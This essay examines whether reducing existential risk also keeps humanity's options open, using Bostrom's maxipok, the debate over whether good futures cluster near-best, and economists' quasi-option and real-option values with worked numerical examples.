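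Suppose people have an 80% chance of choosing a flourishing future worth 1 and a 20% chance of choosing a mediocre one worth 0.5. The expected value is 0.9. A new technology then makes a permanent dictatorship possible, worth 0. Almost nobody wants it, but there is a 10% chance that a small group will impose it. If the other two futures keep their relative chances, the expected value falls to 0.81, even though people can now reach three futures instead of two.

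A measure of options also needs to weight good futures by how likely they are. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) describes two people with identical options. Regina reliably does what she has decided to do, while Willy nearly always gives in to temptation. Standard measures count them as equally free, but an option that requires willpower is worth much less to Willy. A civilisation like Willy could keep an excellent future within reach for centuries and never choose it. The regime in Greaves's example, which rebels have a 1% chance of overthrowing, also leaves every good future possible but unlikely.

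Persson warns against grading options by how useful they are now, because an inferior one may soon be superior. This is good advice for a farmer choosing which seeds to store, since a poor variety does no harm in the barn. It is riskier when the options are regimes, because a bad one can seize power. The warning is still a reason to be unsure about the grades, and to allow some chance that a future that looks mediocre today is really the best one.

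The economist Kenneth Arrow's measure of freedom can include uncertainty about what a person will prefer. Like Kreps's formula, it takes the expected value of the best option across the preferences the person might turn out to have. Foster shows that counting options is a special case, in which every possible ordering of the options is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with. Counting therefore suits people who have no idea which futures are better, but hardly anyone is that uncertain about whether extinction is worse than a flourishing civilisation.

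Arrow's formula still assumes that people get the best item available. Without that assumption, the natural weight for each future is the chance that it comes about, whether or not people choose it. A sum weighted this way is the expected value of the decision. "Keep options open" then stops being a separate rule and becomes advice to estimate expected value properly, by including what people could still do later.

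People who value freedom in itself can accept this method but disagree about the values given to outcomes. They can say that a future people chose is better than an otherwise identical future that somebody imposed on them. Counting freedom as part of the outcome may also be the tidiest way to combine it with people's other preferences. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion of using preferences to supplement freedom in ranking menus, and finds that the resulting ranking is transitive only if the person's own preferences already include the freedom criterion. Carter's view leads to a less tidy method, with a separate term for the amount of freedom. This term counts in favour of keeping even bad options, though their badness can outweigh it.

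They also care who has the options. Persson distinguishes a person's own options from those that exist in the world. A fisherman who sells the last cod can do more with the money, but nobody can buy cod any more. A generation that divided up all the reachable star systems might have more options than any before it while leaving its descendants very few. A wise dictator might keep every good future within reach but let nobody else help decide between them. If the dictator would choose as well as the public, expected value gives no reason to object unless freedom is part of what makes a future valuable. Carter does have a reason to object. He told Costella that individuals have a right to equal freedom, and that the strongest principle would give everyone as much freedom as possible on equal terms.

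## Does reducing existential risk already keep options open?

Nick Bostrom defends maxipok partly by arguing that it preserves options. In a passage headed "Keeping our options alive" in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he starts from the premise that people may not yet know which outcomes would be best, and may not even be able to imagine them. If humanity asked a genie for a particular kind of society, the wish could therefore be a terrible mistake, even if the genie carried it out perfectly.

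Bostrom thinks humanity should get into a better position before it chooses its ends. He describes that position with four conditions:

- People have far more intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement.
- They are far better at solving problems that need worldwide coordination.
- They have far greater technology and physical resources.
- Their values have not become corrupted along the way.

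Coordination, technology and resources give people more futures to choose from. Knowledge and judgement help them see what each future would be like, and uncorrupted values make them more likely to pick a good one. A civilisation that has died out or collapsed for good can't gain these advantages, so Bostrom concludes that humanity must prevent existential catastrophe. On this view, maxipok is already the rule for keeping options open.

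Bostrom also argues that people should aim for a sustainable trajectory, which may differ from a sustainable state. A rocket climbing towards orbit burns fuel at a rate it can't sustain, but if it throttled back to save fuel it would fall to Earth, and once in orbit it needs hardly any. Likewise, humanity may have to pass through a dangerous period of technological growth to reach lasting safety. Bostrom doesn't conclude that faster growth is always better, since some technologies could be fatal to a civilisation that acquires them before it has enough insight and coordination. But his argument counts against a world government that makes people safer by fixing their present values forever.

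### When survival and options come apart

A civilisation can survive and still lose most of its options. For example, a stable regime could coordinate the whole planet, have advanced technology and protect its subjects from every disaster, but never let anyone reconsider its values.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, raised a broader form of this problem. Bostrom's case for maxipok rests on how much value the future could contain. Beckstead replied that this is a reason to care about every lasting change in the world's course, which he called a trajectory change. Preventing extinction is only an extreme example. Edison's invention of the light bulb wasn't a change of this kind, because somebody else would have invented it a little later. The US Constitution is different, because another group of men could easily have written another document,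 and the one that was adopted is now hard to change.

Bostrom answered by e-mail that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, including permanent lock-in to a "radically suboptimal state". This removes much of the conflict between reducing existential risk and keeping options open, but some remains, because the world government's 5% loss is neither radical nor drastic.

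The definition of existential catastrophe needs the word "drastic", which leaves some permanent losses of options outside it. Counting every permanent loss, however small, would remove the conflict by definition, but following Maxipok would then lead to terrible choices. Suppose bioterrorism has a 90% chance of killing everyone and the permanent world government would prevent it. Accepting the government makes the 5% loss certain, and that loss would now count as a catastrophe, while refusing leaves a 10% chance of avoiding any catastrophe. Following Maxipok would therefore mean refusing, although accepting has an expected value of 0.95 and refusing 0.10.

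The alternative is to drop the threshold and weigh each loss by its size. Bostrom told Beckstead that anyone who keeps weakening a principle to make it more likely to be correct will end up with something like "maximize expected good", which he considered perfectly sterile. He has a point, since that advice doesn't tell anyone what to work on, but a vague rule may be more useful than a clear one in cases where only the vague rule gives the right answer.

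Bostrom's definition also mentions humanity's "potential", which is naturally read as its options. Greaves considers several ways to make the term precise and concludes that potential, sensibly understood, is equivalent to expected value. If potential meant the value of the best future that remains possible, even extinction would not reduce it, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. A quantum fluctuation could in theory restore humanity down to the last atom. If potential meant the expected value of the future provided humanity follows the best possible course from now on, the definition would leave out permanent dictatorships, which worry people precisely because humanity would not be following that course.

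If she is right, an option matters under maxipok only because losing it would lower expected value. Her preferred definition requires the loss to be permanent, but she adds this condition to exclude an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of suffering people and everything then returns to normal. She mentions that one could also require irreversibility. Such conditions narrow the term to the cases people worry about, but don't imply that a loss is worse because nobody can reverse it.

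### Existential impact and trajectory impact

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula that shows where the 5% loss goes. It compares an action x with a baseline b, in which people waste whatever time or money they control:

Overall impact = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid catastrophe. The first term of the sum is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

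Without the world government, P is 0.99 and K is 1. With it, P is 1 and K is 0.95. The government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The same method works for the version in which people don't yet know whether the government's values are good and may be able to dissolve it.

| Choice | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Overall impact |
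|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent world government | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| World government that people can dissolve | +0.005 | 0 | +0.005 |

The exit halves the government's existential impact but removes the whole trajectory loss. Someone who looked only at existential impact would see the exit's drawback and miss its benefit.

The split between existential and trajectory impact depends on how large a loss must be to count as drastic. If the permanent government makes the future 60% less valuable, a threshold of 90% puts the whole loss under trajectory impact. A threshold of 50% makes the loss existential, and the formula then overstates it, because it assumes that every existential catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, while this one leaves a future worth 0.40. Under either threshold, accepting the government lowers the expected value by 0.59. A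 broader definition of existential catastrophe can make maxipok a better guide, but it doesn't change which choice is better.

MacAskill and Assadi also restate maxipok in these terms, as the claim that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact should achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

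Critics object that this is no longer Bostrom's principle. He proposed a rule of thumb, which can be more or less useful than other rules people might follow, but not true or false. Proving that better actions exist isn't enough reason to give it up, because people would also need a practical way to find those actions. The objection seems right about Bostrom's wording, but it doesn't justify the way people have used his argument. Beckstead observed in 2013 that many people in the effective altruism movement cited it as their main reason to think the best giving opportunities must be charities focused on existential risk. That is a claim about which actions are best, so it can be false.

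### Are most futures either near-worthless or near-best?

Even as a rule of thumb, maxipok works only if cases like Strong World Government are rare. Bostrom told Beckstead that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into two groups, very good and very bad. He accepted that if many equally plausible futures lay in between, people would need "a more complicated calculation".

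MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy. In their version, the difference human-originating life makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to either zero or some high value, and no action can move the outcome outside those two clusters. They agree that maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can meaningfully change the chance of catastrophe and differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters.

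The more risk people can remove, the larger these differences can be before maxipok gives the wrong answer. Although a future worth 95% of the best one could count as near-best under Dichotomy, the world government's 5% loss still outweighs the 1% risk it removes. Here the premise supports maxipok only if surviving futures differ by less than 1%. If the government removed a 20% risk, they could differ by nearly 20% and maxipok would still give the right answer.

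There are serious arguments for Dichotomy, although it seems unlikely at first because a permanent dictator could try to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between. Each argument has different implications for the value of keeping options open.

### Would surviving civilisations converge on the good?

Bostrom suggested to Beckstead that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track" over time. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures only objects that come close enough.

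A great future may be a very narrow target, but that alone doesn't make people unlikely to converge on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because designers aimed at flight. People might likewise aim at a great future and reach it.

According to an argument from economics, if future people are enormously rich, even weak moral motives could lead them to spend nearly all of their resources on moral causes. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral causes. Each extra dollar spent on herself adds less satisfaction than the one before, while each dollar spent on causes adds about the same. If her moral motives are so weak that she supports causes only after spending $100,000 on herself, she gives nothing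 when she has $50,000 but 99.99% of her money when she has $1 billion.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't level off. Someone may want to live for as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. A person who wants to be the richest in the world will stop caring about more wealth once she is, but if many people want this, they can compete without limit. People who do spend on moral causes may also choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

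People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, are more likely to converge, because sharing evidence and arguments should bring their views closer together. But if one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, they can agree on every fact and still pursue different things. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill considers a near-best future very unlikely by default and thinks people would have to try very hard to bring it about. He also asks how far groups that never agree could get through compromise and trade.

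Under strong convergence, people would reach the same destination from almost any starting point, so closing off a few options would usually do little harm. For example, a formal exit from the world government would hardly matter, because even a badly designed government would improve as its members learned.

But people whose moral views improve also need the power to act on them. MacAskill and Assadi note that decision-makers who expect moral arguments to change their minds could irreversibly commit their resources to their original purpose. Suppose a free civilisation has a 90% chance of converging on a future worth 1 and a 10% chance of one worth 0.1, while a permanent government rules out convergence and guarantees 0.1. The free civilisation's expected value is 0.91, so the government destroys 89% of it. Anyone who believes in convergence should therefore worry a great deal about lock-in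 that prevents it. With a 50% threshold, this lock-in counts as an existential catastrophe, so they can oppose it under maxipok.

### Does value have a ceiling?

Dichotomy could also be true because a near-best future is easy to reach. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace, on an Earth that has recovered from environmental damage. Few people would give up a guarantee of this for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. Perhaps value has an upper limit and such a society is already close to it. A limit would also explain why people shouldn't make enormous sacrifices for a tiny chance of an even larger gain.

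One such theory measures value by tanh(w), where w is total wellbeing. The curve rises steeply, then flattens just below 1. Suppose w is 3 without the world government, which gives a value of 0.995. If the government reduces wellbeing by 5%, to 2.85, value falls only to 0.993. Refusing the government keeps the 1% risk of extinction, so its expected value is 0.985. On this theory, people should accept the government, as maxipok recommends.

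This depends on the ceiling being low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't there already, since otherwise there would be little reason to care about the long-term future. The theory also makes today's decisions depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared. If aliens already account for a vast amount of wellbeing, everything humanity could add would cover only a small, almost straight section of the curve. A 5% loss of wellbeing would then once again remove about 5% of the value that humanity adds, and people should refuse.

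MacAskill and Assadi think badness has no corresponding limit. If the whole solar system were full of beings in agony, ten times as many of them would seem to be about ten times as bad. The reachable universe has roughly 10²² star systems, so the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, a conclusion that can't support maxipok. One reply is that lives of agony would be rare as long as people were free to end them, but this doesn't cover cases where someone keeps victims alive as a threat against others.

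If there is a limit to how good things can get but not to how bad, options differ greatly in value. Being able to leave a terrible society could be worth more than every other option combined, while being able to switch from one good society to a slightly better one is worth almost nothing. A civilisation that accepted this theory would have little reason to keep every possible utopia within reach, but a very strong reason to make sure it could remove a cruel government.

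### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The third argument for Dichotomy, which requires no assumption about convergence or ceilings, is that one use of matter and energy might produce far more value than any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation devoted to valorium would have an enormously good future, and nearly every other civilisation would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Their hypothesis is that the other positive uses of resources that people are likely to choose produce, on average, less than a thousandth of the value of the best use.

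The word "likely" is important because the relevant comparison is with what future people might actually do. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but this doesn't show that a worthless future is likely. General Motors makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is one.

The evidence is mixed on whether some human experiences are far more intense than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic fits in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may too. Both could be true if the differences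 are small within one kind of experience and huge between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

People's attitudes to gambles count against the hypothesis. Most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral decade. But they may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, and humans didn't evolve to have it. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the hypothesis.

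If the gap is this large, keeping options open is extremely valuable. Suppose a permanent world government guarantees an ordinary, pleasant future worth 0.001. Without it, humanity has a 1% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a future worth 1, and an 89% chance of the ordinary future. Refusing the world government has an expected value of about 0.101, roughly a hundred times that of accepting it. The ordinary future could still be good. A contributor to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* points out that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could still be wildly better than the world today.

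Bostrom's argument also works best in this situation. The pleasant lock-in loses 99% of the expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds, and refusing it follows from maxipok. A defender of maxipok may therefore need only a weaker premise than Dichotomy: that most lock-ins leading away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value the future would otherwise have had. Following maxipok would then preserve the most important options, though it would give no guidance in the remaining cases.

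### Divided resources and divided opinions

MacAskill and Assadi have an objection to Dichotomy that applies even if valorium exists. Groups with different values may divide the reachable universe, and perhaps only some will use their shares well. If the groups that use their shares well hold 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible one. Individuals might also split their own wealth between good causes, bad causes and themselves. The future's value could then fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum, and people could raise it by making better values slightly more common before the division.

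Division also allows a civilisation to lose its options gradually. Suppose eleven successive agreements each remove 20% of the future's remaining expected value. No single agreement comes near even the 50% threshold, but together they destroy 91% of the value. A follower of maxipok who foresaw the whole series would resist it from the start, but one who judged each agreement separately might accept them all.

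If there are thousands of groups, good and bad uses may add up to much the same total whatever happens to any one group. Survival until the division would then matter most. People could still affect the total if they could change which values were common everywhere, but that is much harder than improving one government.

Uncertainty about these questions also weakens the case for maxipok. Suppose the world government lowers the future's value by no more than the negligible variation within the upper cluster if Dichotomy is true, and by the usual 5% if it is false. Suppose too that the future is otherwise equally valuable in both cases. Accepting the government to remove a 1% risk is then right only for someone more than 80% confident in Dichotomy.

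Equal stakes are a large assumption. If the future would be ten times as valuable with Dichotomy as without it, 29% confidence is enough. Someone might defend such a difference by assuming that an everyday event, such as stubbing a toe, has the same value on every theory, so that the theory with the most extreme best futures has the most at stake. MacAskill and Assadi reply that, by this method, theories on which the best uses are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better would matter even more than one with a ratio of a thousand, and that the expected value has no limit unless each theory is far less probable than the last. They conclude that such comparisons give too much weight to extreme theories.

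Bostrom conceded part of this in his reply to Beckstead. He wrote that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the value of the long-term outcome might vary with them. He suggested that people with different priorities could agree on creating a civilisation that can be trusted to resolve uncertainty about values, and to find compromises where it can't. This is close to the intermediate state that MacAskill now calls viatopia.

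### When survival should still come first

Many ways of reducing existential risk don't close off any options worth keeping. Deflecting an asteroid, for example, doesn't determine how people will be governed afterwards. Such work makes survival more likely without worsening humanity's long-term trajectory, so there is reason to do it whether the aim is to maximise the chance of survival or to keep options open.

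Where reducing existential risk conflicts with keeping options open, survival should still come first if the risk is larger than the expected loss from closing options off. Even a small risk can outweigh that loss if the loss would probably fade, or if nobody can tell which institutions will turn out to be harmful. MacAskill and Assadi agree that reducing existential risk remains important, but they want to add other "grand challenges", in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

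Bostrom told Beckstead that maxipok doesn't settle whether direct or indirect methods are better. Its followers therefore need not work on specific dangers and can support better education or political institutions if these make catastrophe less likely. They may protect many of the same options as people who aim to keep options open, though for a different reason.

Rival powers may also find it easier to agree on survival. The United States, China and Russia could all promise not to do things that would kill everyone, even while disagreeing about almost every other feature of a good future. They would have much more to fight about if they had to judge which values or institutions should last. An agreement to put off dividing space would have to settle less than an agreement on who gets what, but whichever country was ahead would have to give up its lead.

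## How do economists value the ability to decide later?

An agreement to put off dividing space would give people time to learn, but it would also delay any good that settlers could do there. Economists developed a method for weighing one against the other in the 1970s, for decisions about land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who must decide whether to develop wild land. The planner knows what development would be worth in the first period, but won't learn what it would be worth in the second until just before that period begins. Once developed, the land can never be restored. The standard method was to replace each uncertain benefit with its average and approve the project if expected benefits exceeded costs. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, looked at a ring road around Paris that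 threatened public forests, and proved that this method leads planners to approve irreversible projects too often.

The method goes wrong because it ignores the planner's ability to act on the news. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it if that turns out to be the better use, but developing it now has an expected value that averages the good and bad outcomes, with no chance to respond to either. A project can therefore be worth postponing even when its expected net value is positive. This holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who ranks gambles by their expected value alone.

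Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of preservation "quasi-option value". It is the value of expected learning if the planner postpones the irreversible step. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older idea of option value, which depends on how much people dislike risk and can be negative.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare quasi-option value to a tax on development. A planner who ignores future learning will make the right choice if development carries a charge equal to the quasi-option value. Development can still go ahead under such a charge. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that people should then weigh those benefits against the costs as usual.

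Fisher and Hanemann (1989) work through a partly invented example in *Option Value*. In the 1970s researchers found a wild relative of maize in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. It grows back every year without replanting, so breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop, but only if nobody has ploughed up its habitat. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25% chance that preservation pays off, and calculate an expected future benefit of $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. A planner who looked only at these averages would develop as soon as today's benefits favoured it at all. But preservation might still turn out better, and being able to act on that discovery is worth $328 million. The planner should therefore wait unless today's benefits from development exceed those from preservation by at least that amount.

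Michael Hanemann later clarified that this is a value of information, like the $5 that a perfect forecast was worth to the ice-cream seller, but conditional on not developing the land in the first period. If the planner will develop now regardless, the information is worth nothing because it will arrive too late to use. The quasi-option value may still be positive, since it measures what the information would have been worth if the planner had waited.

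### The option to invest

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) describes their basic case, in which a firm can build a factory that will make one widget per period forever. The firm can't recover the cost of building the factory, and it doesn't yet know the future price of widgets.

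Suppose the factory costs $1,000 and widgets sell for $100 this year. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50 forever, with equal chance, and the interest rate is 10%. The expected income from the factory is worth $1,100 today, so building now has a net value of $100. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price rises. The factory's income will then be worth $1,650, a gain of $650 after the cost of building. Allowing for a year's interest and the 50% chance that the price falls, that gain is worth about $295 today. Waiting is better by about $195, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

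Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to build with a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price but doesn't oblige her to. A firm uses up this option when it invests. The value of the lost option is a cost of the investment, and firms that ignore it will invest too early.

Fisher thought that Dixit and Pindyck's option value and quasi-option value were the same, but Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found a mistake in his proof. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the value of new information and the value of postponement itself. Dixit and Pindyck compare a firm that can wait and learn with one that must invest now or never, whereas quasi-option value is measured by comparing two people who have both waited, only one of whom will learn anything.

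### Traeger's model

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, puts both values into one model with two periods. In the first, people either take an irreversible step or don't. If they take it, they have no choice left in the second. If they don't, they can take it in the second period, by which time the uncertainty is gone. Four quantities are enough to describe the problem:

- A is the expected value of acting now.
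- N is the expected value of never acting.
- P is the expected value of postponing, for people who don't expect to learn anything before they decide.
- L is the expected value of postponing, for people who expect to learn and to act on what they learn.

The values that economists use are differences between these:

Net present value = A − N

Quasi-option value = L − P

Simple option value = P − N

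Dixit-Pindyck value = max(A, L) − max(A, N)

Net present value compares acting now with never acting. Traeger uses the term "simple option value" for what people gain from being able to act later, even if they learn nothing new in the meantime.

His rule is to act now only if the net present value is greater than the quasi-option value and the simple option value combined. The two option values add up to L − N, because P cancels out. Net present value is A − N, so it exceeds their sum only if A, the value of acting now, is greater than L, the value of waiting and learning.

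Suppose the step is adopting a permanent regime that is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or 20. Never adopting it is worth 50, and people lose nothing by adopting it a period late.

| Course of action | What people do | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now (A) | Live with the regime, good or bad | 60 |
| Never adopt (N) | Live without it | 50 |
| Postpone without learning (P) | Adopt later, because 60 still beats 50 | 60 |
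| Wait and learn (L) | Adopt if it is good, refuse if it is bad | 75 |

The net present value is 60 − 50 = 10, so someone using the standard method would adopt the regime. The quasi-option value is 75 − 60 = 15 and the simple option value is 60 − 50 = 10. Their sum, 25, exceeds the net present value, so people should wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 75 − 60 = 15, which is also the amount by which waiting beats adopting now. It equals the quasi-option value here only because nothing is lost by delaying.

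If people could leave the regime after learning that it was bad, and still get the 50 they would have had without joining, adopting it now would also be worth 75. Waiting is better in the example only because adoption is irreversible. Waiting provides the same gain as the exit from the world government did, but by delaying the decision instead of making it possible to undo.

### What delay and poor information do to the result

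Delay usually does some harm, because a good regime adopted late has less time to do good and a rival may act in the meantime. The next table shows what happens if late adoption lowers the regime's value, whether it turns out good or bad.

| Loss from adopting late | Value of waiting and learning | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
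| 0 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 15 | Wait |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 10 | Wait |
| 30 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 40 | 55 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Adopt now |

People bear the loss only if the news is good, because otherwise they never adopt the regime. A loss of 30 therefore lowers the value of waiting by only 15, just enough to cancel its advantage.

The quasi-option value rises from 15 to 20 in the second row, although waiting has become less attractive. Without new information, people would no longer gain anything by adopting the regime late, so information now makes a bigger difference. The size of the quasi-option value therefore doesn't by itself show whether people should wait or act. In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0. If a gain next period is worth 90% as much as a gain today, the net present value is 1 and the quasi-option value is only 0.45. But the simple option value is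 0.9, so the two option values together exceed the net present value and it is better to wait.

Traeger thinks the Dixit-Pindyck value is easier to use as a decision rule, because people should wait whenever it is positive. When it is zero, they need the net present value to tell whether to act now or never. The other two values are more useful for seeing why waiting is better or worse than acting now, since they show the gain from learning and the cost of delay separately.

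The example also assumes perfect information. If a period of study identifies the regime's true value only 75% of the time, a favourable finding raises its expected value to 80 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 40. People would still adopt the regime after a favourable finding and refuse it after an unfavourable one, but waiting would be worth 65 instead of 75. If the study is accurate 62.5% of the time or less, it is worth nothing, like the 70% source in the foundation's choice of grants, because no finding would change the decision. People who propose to wait should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and which findings would change their minds.

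Adding quasi-option value to the other benefits of preservation, as some writers do, can count the same thing twice. In the regime example, the 75 already includes everything that people gain by learning, so adding 15 to it would be a mistake. The economist Myrick Freeman called quasi-option value a product of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it, and Fisher and Hanemann agree, although they dispute other parts of his argument. Quasi-option value needs to be added only when somebody has used averages and forgotten that people can decide again.

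It is hard to say how large the correction is in practice, because few people have measured it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. This effect was considerably smaller than that of ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about Clear Lake in Iowa suggests a larger effect, though the sample is small and the question hypothetical. The compensation people implicitly wanted for committing to cleaner water now, instead of taking another year to learn about it, was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither study is much of a guide to a decision for all of humanity, except in suggesting that the option to wait may be worth a lot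 or very little.

### When more learning does not favour flexibility

The choices discussed so far have been all-or-nothing, but many irreversible choices are a matter of degree, such as how much land to develop or how much power to give a new government. Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the intuitive idea that people who expect to learn more should take smaller irreversible steps in the meantime, though this doesn't always hold.

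In 1980, Larry Epstein found a condition that helps to tell when the prospect of better information should lead people to do less now. Let x be how much they do in the first period, and let J(x, π) be the best expected payoff they can get afterwards, where π stands for the probabilities they will then assign to the possible states of the world. The slope of J with respect to x is what one more unit of x today would add to that later payoff. If the slope is a concave function of π, people should do no more now than they would without the prospect of better information, and if it is convex, they should do no less.

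This is because better information makes people more certain later, in one direction or the other, which spreads out their possible later beliefs without changing the average they expect today. Spreading out a function's inputs in this way lowers its average value if the function is concave and raises it if the function is convex.

Suppose developing one more hectare now will either add 4 to the next generation's welfare or subtract 4, with equal chance, and cannot be undone. If that generation learns nothing before making its own choices, the expected effect is zero. If it learns which is true, the early development gains it nothing in the good case, because it would have developed the hectare anyway. In the bad case it would have kept the hectare wild, so it loses 4. The expected loss is therefore 2, which gives the current generation a stronger reason to leave the hectare alone. Mäler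 (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, proves that this pattern holds generally if first-period and later benefits simply add up, later benefits depend only on the total amount developed, and each extra unit brings less benefit than the one before.

The difficulty arises when an early action also affects later welfare directly, not just by limiting later choices. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies this case to find out when economics supports the precautionary principle. In its model, people consume something that may prove toxic. Part of what they consume early remains in the environment, and the damage is proportional to the accumulated total. Scientists later learn more about how toxic it is.

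Better science then has two opposite effects on how much people should consume today. It will help them manage the danger more efficiently, so they can expect to be better off later and have less reason to hold back now. But it will also make their later consumption depend more on what the scientists find, and prudent people set more aside when their future consumption is more variable.

Gollier and colleagues show that the second effect outweighs the first only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. If v is the value people get from consumption, risk aversion is −v″/v′, which measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as they consume more. Prudence is −v‴/v″, which measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. In the most common family of models, both quantities depend on a constant γ, called relative risk aversion, and the condition becomes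 γ < 1. According to the paper, econometric estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so economists can't assume the condition holds.

In their simulations with γ at 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative science they considered reduces present consumption from 10 to 4. If people also can't remove the substance faster than it decays, consumption falls below 2. With γ at 2, the irreversibility still pushes consumption down, but the other effects push it up, so consumption can rise or fall overall.

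Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the effect is more robust than this suggests. They argue that the conditions Gollier and colleagues found are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold without them. They accept two exceptions, which they consider special cases. One is a numerical example with an oddly shaped benefit function. The other is a person deciding how much to save before she learns what return her savings will earn. Saving more now keeps more options open, but if she strongly prefers steady consumption, the prospect of learning leads her to save less.

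The second exception may be less special than they think. In the standard model it covers everyone whose relative risk aversion is above 1, which is most of the range that Gollier and colleagues report. Salanié and Treich later derived a necessary and sufficient condition in *Option Value and Flexibility*. They found that the effect of future information is generally ambiguous, but they identified every type of model in which it isn't. Gollier and Treich conclude in a chapter that the advice to keep more flexibility under more uncertainty has a "weak economic basis".

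These results do little to weaken the regime example, in which people either adopt a permanent regime or don't. People who adopt it now can't act on what they learn later, so later information can't change the 60 they expect from adopting it and can only raise the value of waiting. The results matter more if people are deciding how much authority to hand over, because authority given today may also make them richer, safer or more vulnerable tomorrow, whatever they choose then. Anyone who argues that people should hand over less because they will soon know more then has to show that these other effects don't outweigh the gain in flexibility.

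### When people can learn only by acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anybody develops the land. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, pointed out that people sometimes have to act to learn. An oil company can't be sure how much oil lies off the coast of California until it drills. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and agree that it strengthens the case for some development. They doubt that it is common in conservation, where the main uncertainty is usually about what the wild land is worth. For example, a biologist can test a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing the forest around it.

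Economists also stress that the right decision depends on how much people have to do before they learn anything. If a company can learn enough from one exploratory well, it should drill one rather than fifty.

Political arrangements look more like oil than like medicinal plants, because people can study a constitution for decades without finding out how officials will behave once they have power under it. If nobody learns anything by waiting, the quasi-option value in the regime example is zero, and adopting the regime is worth 60 whether it happens now or later. But suppose a few countries could try the regime first, at a total cost of 5, and the trial would show whether it was good. The trial would be worth 75 − 5 = 70, which is more than the value of adopting the regime everywhere now.

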